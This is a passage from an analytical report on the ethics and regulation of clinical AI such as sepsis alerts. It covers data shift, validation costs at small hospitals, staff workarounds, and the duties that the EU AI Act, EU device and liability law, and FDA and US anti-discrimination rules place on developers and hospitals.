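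Telling patients that AI is involved doesn't help them judge how good it is. Shao and colleagues cite a study in which patients could not reliably distinguish AI answers from physicians' answers and rated inaccurate AI advice about as highly as doctors' advice, or higher. Patients would learn more from hearing how the system had performed on people like them. But for many products this information may not exist. Only about half of the 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by August 2024 had reported clinical performance studies.

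"People like them" is also hard to define. A narrower group, such as women over 80 with kidney disease, is more relevant to some patients, but as in a subgroup audit, it has fewer cases, so the estimate is less precise. Where the evidence allows, a doctor could honestly say that the software seems to miss about a third of cases in older women. Otherwise, the doctor could say that nobody has tested it enough to know.

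Any such figure also needs a date, since data shift can make it wrong. When the hospital in the example finds that its scores have been too low, it should look for patients who developed sepsis without an alert while the scores were low and tell them, or their families, what happened. The developer should tell the other 39 hospitals about the problem.

### Hospitals that cannot afford to test

Local validation takes far more time per patient at a small hospital than at a large one. In the earlier example, finding 100 sepsis cases by reading records took about 830 hours. That is about one minute per patient for a hospital with 50,000 patients a year, and 25 minutes per patient for one with 2,000.

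Requiring every hospital to validate its own models could deprive patients at poor hospitals of useful tools. Without such a rule, these patients might get tools that nobody has tested on them. Both outcomes are unjust. Because responsibility depends on who can know about a problem and who can prevent it, some of the duty should move to the parties with more capacity. Developers could pay for testing at small hospitals, regulators could organize pooled studies, and large hospitals could share their methods and staff. Small hospitals would still have to report software changes and suspected errors, because nobody else can see them.

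Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, finds a more severe form of this problem in many African health systems. Foreign companies often develop the models, train them on data that may underrepresent African patients, and decide which risks are acceptable. Local hospitals may lack the capacity to audit, change or contest these models. Yet when a patient is harmed, local clinicians usually have to explain what happened. Overworked clinicians with no colleague to consult may also find it reasonable to rely on the software, even when that is risky.

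Even accurate predictions can leave out facts that matter to a patient's care. In one of Mussie's examples, a model gives an older widow at a rural clinic low priority for referral to a distant hospital because her medical risk is moderate. Her clinician knows that her only caregiver is available now and that she may never be able to make the journey later. The model doesn't have this information, so the clinician needs real authority to overrule it.

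Mussie proposes that developers, vendors and institutions share responsibility, and that local clinicians and patients help design and validate the systems. Mussie also proposes a "relational impact assessment" of how a system affects trust, family involvement and clinicians' ability to disagree. In a study by Mussie and colleagues of older people's care in Ethiopia, families' wishes sometimes outweighed both the patient's preferences and the clinician's advice, and staff limited what they told patients. A disclosure policy that assumes patients decide alone may not work well there, but Mussie also warns that families can silence vulnerable patients.

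The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often imported models fail or who gets the blame. Another assessment could also burden the hospitals least able to afford it, unless the developer or a public body pays. Still, clinics are responsible for models that outsiders control, which is a strong reason to place more duties on developers, who can change the model, than on a clinic that can only accept or reject it.

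### Resilience as a burden on staff

Critics could object that praising resilience excuses bad design. If a sepsis alert does not show how old a blood count is, experienced nurses will learn to look it up on another screen. The hospital may then record few missed cases and call its service resilient, while the nurses do extra work every night to make up for a fault that the developer could correct. Because their workaround succeeds, the developer may never hear of the problem. If a tired nurse forgets the extra step, the hospital may treat it as her error, making her the crumple zone in Elish's sense.

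The objection is correct about services that merely cope. It is weaker against resilience as Hollnagel defines it, which also requires a service to learn. A hospital that relies on the same workaround every night has not learned much. But the hospital can easily miss this problem if it counts only harm to patients, so it should also record how often staff correct or work around the software and how long this takes. If each extra check takes two minutes and staff do 60 a day, they lose about 730 hours a year to the faulty screen.

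How much a hospital may ask of its staff also depends on who can prevent a failure. Clinicians have to deal with surprises that nobody could reasonably have designed for, such as a new virus, but they should not have to compensate indefinitely for a known fault that the developer could repair. Until the fault is repaired, the hospital owes them enough time for the extra work and should not blame them for occasional lapses.

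### The cost of waiting

The opposite objection is that too much caution harms patients by withholding tools that work. London complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate their own predictive ability and undervalue statistical methods. If so, a hospital that keeps relying on clinicians alone is also taking a risk, though the familiar approach may feel safer.

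An invented example shows what a six-month silent test might cost. Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients a month. If a new alert works there as it did elsewhere, it prevents two deaths per 100 patients. If it doesn't work, it distracts staff and causes one extra death per 100. Let p be the probability that it works. Using the alert during those six months, instead of running it silently, would save on average

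12p − 6(1 − p) lives

This is positive if p is above one-third, so looking only at those months would often favor immediate use. But if the hospital then used a harmful alert for another five years without noticing, it would cause 60 deaths. A reliable test would prevent an average of 60(1 − p) deaths over that period. Testing first is therefore better if

60(1 − p) > 12p − 6(1 − p), or p < 85%

A hospital that was 95% sure of the benefit would do better to start at once, while one that was 70% sure would do better to test first. This result assumes that nobody would notice the harm during those five years. If good monitoring would reveal it within months, waiting is harder to justify. The hospital could also introduce the alert on randomly chosen wards first, so that some patients can benefit while it learns whether the alert works.

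Poor hospitals may have the most to gain from a tool that fills in for specialists they lack, but they are the least able to notice when it fails. If they are told to wait until they can afford full local validation, their patients may never benefit. If developers and public bodies paid for monitoring, these hospitals could start sooner without putting their patients at greater risk.

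## Laws, regulators' guidance and clinical standards

Lawmakers have turned some of these ethical duties into legal ones, mainly for developers and, in the European Union, increasingly for hospitals. An EU regulation binds companies and hospitals directly, while a directive takes effect through national laws. Regulators' guidance and professional standards are usually not binding. An EU law can be in force for years before anyone has to comply with it, so Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) uses "applicable" for rules that a regulator can enforce. As of December 2026, the parts of the EU's AI Act that matter most for clinical decision systems are not yet applicable in this sense.

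### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest remaining requirements for high-risk systems. It divides these requirements between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, usually a hospital in the case of clinical decision systems.

| Article | Binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use data that represent the patients and setting the system is for, and look for bias in them |
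| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Keep it accurate and robust throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on performance after sale, following a written plan |

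Article 15 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to a rule on data shift. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A laboratory feed that stops sending lactate results would clearly count, but a new virus fits less well because the software and its inputs may all be working as designed. The article also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after sale. A developer can create the same loop by retraining a locked model once a year on records that its own alerts have altered.

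Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since physicians with AI training still followed wrong advice in the trials described earlier. Under Article 26, hospitals must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These criteria resemble the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. A nurse with eight patients and no time to check an alert arguably lacks the necessary support, but the article sets no staffing level.

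None of these articles sets a minimum sensitivity, a limit on drift or a share of errors that overseers have to catch. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and a developer who follows them will be presumed to comply. European standards bodies are behind schedule, one of the reasons lawmakers gave for postponing the duties.

In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared. They offer hospitals a ten-step plan that includes validating each system on site. They wrote the plan for an August 2026 deadline, which lawmakers postponed a few weeks after the paper appeared.

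### Which date applies to medical devices

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is as a product covered by existing safety law (Annex I), such as a medical device that needs approval from a notified body, an organization that EU states designate to check products. The second is through a listed sensitive use (Annex III), such as ranking emergency calls or triaging emergency patients.

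The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed both sets of duties. According to Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on July 27, 2026, and the duties now apply from December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The lawmakers' agreement in May settled a long dispute by keeping medical devices in the high-risk regime, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

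The deadline for a sepsis alert sold as a medical device is therefore August 2028, but the deadline for the dispatch center's triage model from the start of the report is December 2027. If the triage model is also a medical device, both routes apply, and the Omnibus requires the developer to use the approval procedure in device law. This requirement does not clearly settle which deadline applies, so a cautious developer would plan for December 2027.

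A hospital's duties also depend on why the EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for the uses listed in Annex III, although Dennstädt and colleagues include the assessment among the mandatory steps. A sepsis alert that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device does not need one.

Further changes may follow before 2028. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission must specify by August 2, 2027, which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. Developers are therefore preparing for duties without knowing their exact scope.

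A few parts of the Act already apply. Chatbot providers must make sure patients know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A hospital that has developed a chatbot under its own name counts as its provider. Providers and hospitals must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that hospitals no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of knowledge. The stricter training requirement in Article 26 remains, but it takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

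The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, which should help hospitals with subgroup audits, such as checking whether a model misses more disease in one group.

The EU AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties for such systems begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption could discourage developers from making major repairs to an aging sepsis model, since those repairs would subject it to the new duties.

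### European device law and product liability

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied to manufacturers of clinical software since 2021. It puts software in a higher risk class when a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, so a sepsis alert normally needs a notified body's approval. The manufacturer must show that the software performs as intended and reduce the risks from a single fault, such as a missing input. After sale, the manufacturer must follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious ones.

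The regulation does not mention data shift by name, though a good surveillance plan would include checks for it. The larger gap is that the regulation imposes few requirements on hospitals. A hospital that changes its laboratory software has no specific duty under device law to recheck the models that depend on it.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for EU states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The patient must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence. It can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

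For data shift, the most important provision concerns updates. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that did not exist at the time of sale, but it can't use this defense if the defect comes from missing updates that were necessary for safety and within its control. This exception might cover a sepsis model that nobody recalibrated after a change in treatment, but no court has had time to decide such a case.

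The EU Product Liability Directive deters carelessness but does not help detect failures, because a patient has to suspect the software before suing. It also targets manufacturers rather than hospitals. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, so claims against hospitals still depend on national law.

### When US law treats decision support as a device

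In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
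3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The statute binds developers, and FDA interprets it in nonbinding guidance, most recently on January 29, 2026. Under this guidance, a single potassium result in a patient's record is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyzes them is a device.

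| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from guidelines and shows how the patient matches them | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Gives one output but otherwise meets the criteria |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Leaves too little time for review |
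| Alerts staff to sepsis | Device | Gives a specific, time-critical output |
| Alerts staff to deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device | Analyzes a pattern and is time-critical |
| Highlights abnormalities on a scan | Device | Analyzes an image |

The second row reflects the main change from the 2022 guidance. FDA still holds that a single specific output fails Criterion 3, but it will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

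Law firms disagreed about a second change. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an article on JD Supra, reported that FDA had retreated from its concerns about automation bias and time-critical decisions, and so widened the exemption. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* concluded that time-critical software is still a device. FDA had added to the confusion in its first version, of January 6, by removing most references to time-critical use from Criterion 3 but leaving one behind, as the National Law Review noted. The reissue of January 29 deleted that reference, according to the revision history reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

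The guidance supports Arnall Golden Gregory on the practical result. FDA moved time pressure out of Criterion 3, but it still considers both time pressure and the level of automation under Criterion 4. It explains that automation bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information. Two FDA officials confirmed this reading in a March presentation (Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being a device, so an urgent alert remains a device whichever one it fails.

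Some software that is not intended for urgent decisions also fails Criterion 4. In one of FDA's examples, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because the developer does not disclose its inputs, the makeup of its training data or the variables that most influenced a recommendation. For software to meet the criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the data and validation results in plain language, and that the software show when an input is missing or corrupted.

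This approach assumes that clinicians will review the basis for a recommendation if they can. Evidence on automation bias casts doubt on that assumption, and FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases". Software that FDA does not regulate as a device is also exempt from its requirements for reporting problems after release. Such software now includes long-term cardiovascular risk models, even though they became miscalibrated as more people took statins. Having more time to make a decision does not help a doctor see that a model overestimates every patient's risk.

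### Predetermined change control plans

A developer who changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs FDA's permission again. A 2022 law lets FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the method for testing and releasing them. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

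Suppose a plan for a sepsis model allows retraining on new adult patients. The developer may release a new version if that version detects at least 80% of the 400 sepsis cases in a fixed test set and raises false alarms for no more than 10% of patients without sepsis. The developer can release a version that detects 330 cases (82.5%) and stays within the false-alarm limit, but the old version stays in use if the new one detects only 310 (77.5%). Extending the model to children would require a new submission however well it performed, because the plan covers only adults. Adding a recommendation for a particular antibiotic would also require a new submission.

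Rules like those in AEGIS could serve as the testing method in such a plan. But the plan permits updates and does not require them, so a developer with an approved plan can still let a model drift for years. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning, under which changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### FDA's work on performance after release

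In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It proposed recommending that developers describe their training data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and, where appropriate, include a plan for monitoring performance after release. Even final guidance would not bind developers, but FDA can require monitoring as a condition of authorizing a particular device.

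In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and developers rely on, what prompts them to investigate a decline, and how clinicians' use of a device affects the results. The questions show that the agency considers data shift a real problem for devices it has already authorized. Neither the questions nor the agency's August 2026 paper on generative AI devices created new duties.

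### Discrimination, transparency and the UK's reforms

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the prohibition to decision tools. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

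The search for such tools starts with their inputs, but bias can also come from the outcome a tool predicts. The care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, yet it underestimated Black patients' needs. The rule's general ban might cover a tool like this, but a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would not find the bias.

A separate US rule covers predictive tools in health records software when the vendor seeks federal certification, as the major vendors do. From January 2025, it required vendors to show users how a tool was trained and tested, including for fairness, and how the vendor maintains it. In December 2025, the government proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on vendors. Without this disclosure, a hospital may not know which patients the vendor tested the tool on, though disclosure alone does not make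 a tool accurate.

Since June 2025, the UK's device regulator has required manufacturers selling in Great Britain to run a more detailed surveillance system after sale and report serious incidents faster. The regulator also works with developers, in a program called AI Airlock, to test how its rules apply to products that change. A national commission set up in September 2025 is advising on a wider framework for AI in health care. The surveillance rules bind only manufacturers, and neither the test program nor the commission's advice binds hospitals.

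### Reporting and accreditation standards

Professional standards cover some of what the laws leave out. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe their patients, report calibration and state how they examined fairness. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers reports of the first small studies of a system in live use, including details about the system's users, its errors and how it fits into their work. Researchers have to follow these standards only when a journal requires it. Neither standard sets a minimum performance, so a paper can meet every item in TRIPOD+AI and still describe a poor model.

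FUTURE-AI (2025) covers more than reporting. It sets out 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on, covering fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. These include testing a tool at the site where clinicians will use it, monitoring it and auditing it regularly.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to create a governance structure, check AI tools for bias, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it, but this could change if the Joint Commission added the advice to its accreditation standards.

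The World Health Organization issues guidance for governments, developers and hospitals. In 2021 it set out six ethical principles, and in 2024 it recommended independent audits of large general-purpose models after their release. Governments are not required to adopt these recommendations.

There is little evidence that people follow such standards. In a 2022 review of 152 studies of machine learning models, Andaur Navarro and colleagues found that the typical paper reported only 39% of the items in the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of US hospitals, in which 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Both results predate the newest standards, so they don't show whether those work better. A hospital could also have answered yes to the survey even if its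 test was small or never repeated.

### One sepsis model under both regimes

The earlier example of the missing lactate results shows how these rules work together. Suppose a change of laboratory software causes the same fault at two hospitals, one in the EU and one in the United States, and halves many risk scores at each.

| Failure | EU, December 2026 | EU, from August 2028 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
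| The software treats missing results as normal | Device law requires the developer to control this risk | Article 15 also applies | FDA's review should address it |
| The hospital changes its laboratory software without rechecking the model | No specific duty | Article 26 requires monitoring according to the instructions | No specific federal duty |
| Scores become too low, but nobody recognizes an incident | Depends on the developer's surveillance plan | Articles 26 and 72 require monitoring but set no limit | No general duty to check calibration |
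| False alarms lead nurses to ignore correct alerts | No specific duty | Hospital must appoint competent overseers | No specific federal duty |

A reviewer has the best chance of catching the fault before the sale, by asking what the model does without a lactate result. After that, both regimes depend heavily on incident reports. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but someone must first suspect the device. Suppose 200 patients develop sepsis while the scores are wrong, 30 of them die, and prompt alerts would have saved four of the 30. Patients also die of sepsis after prompt treatment, so nobody reading the 30 records could reliably identify those four. Someone can detect the failure only by comparing the 200 observed cases with the 100 that the model predicted.

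Starting in 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, but Article 26 bases this duty on the developer's instructions. If those instructions only require checking that the software is running, a hospital could comply without comparing predicted and observed cases. The duty may not apply if the model was on the market before the duty began and has not changed much since.

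A concept shift can go undetected even when everyone complies with these laws. For example, a new treatment may halve patients' risk while the inputs remain correct, the software works as approved and no patient is obviously injured. The developer might detect the change if hospitals send it patient outcomes as well as inputs, but none of these laws specifies how many outcomes are enough or how large an error requires action. A single error limit for all models would be hard to justify because performance varies so much between hospitals. Regulators could instead require each developer to set its own limit before sale and publish the results.

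Neither regime measures whether oversight works. A hospital can appoint a trained nurse with full authority to override the alert and never test how many errors the nurse catches. Alert fatigue may develop slowly on one ward even if the software has no defect.

### The case for fewer rules

Supporters of deregulation argue that rules delay useful tools and make companies prove the same thing twice. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington sees no fundamental shift in the guidance, because FDA kept many of its existing policies.

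In Europe, the debate is mainly about the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe was disappointed that medical devices stayed under the high-risk rules while industrial AI won an exemption. It had wanted developers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The law firm Baker McKenzie agrees in *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) that device law already has the necessary structure and could deal with AI through targeted guidance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo thinks that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real".

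The Commission also proposed a more far-reaching change on December 16, 2025, to simplify device law. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026), this proposal might free medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It is separate from the Omnibus, which left those requirements in place when it was adopted.

Defenders of the Act reply that the two laws serve different purposes. Dennstädt and colleagues accept that the administrative burden is substantial, but they see device law as covering clinical safety and performance, and the Act as adding transparency, bias control and protection of fundamental rights. Baker McKenzie concedes part of this, noting that the Act addresses bias and the quality of training data more explicitly.

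The argument about overlap is strongest for developers, who may have to document the same test under two laws. It is much weaker for hospitals because device law has no equivalent of Article 26. If lawmakers moved medical devices out of the Act without replacing that article, a hospital that changed its laboratory software would again have no specific duty to check its sepsis alert. Lawmakers could instead let developers file a single set of documents and keep the hospital's duty to monitor.

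Keeping that duty would burden small hospitals most, and some might keep records that satisfy an inspector yet still miss a decline. The delay until 2028 gives developers and public bodies time to set up shared testing for these hospitals, but the Omnibus does not require them to.
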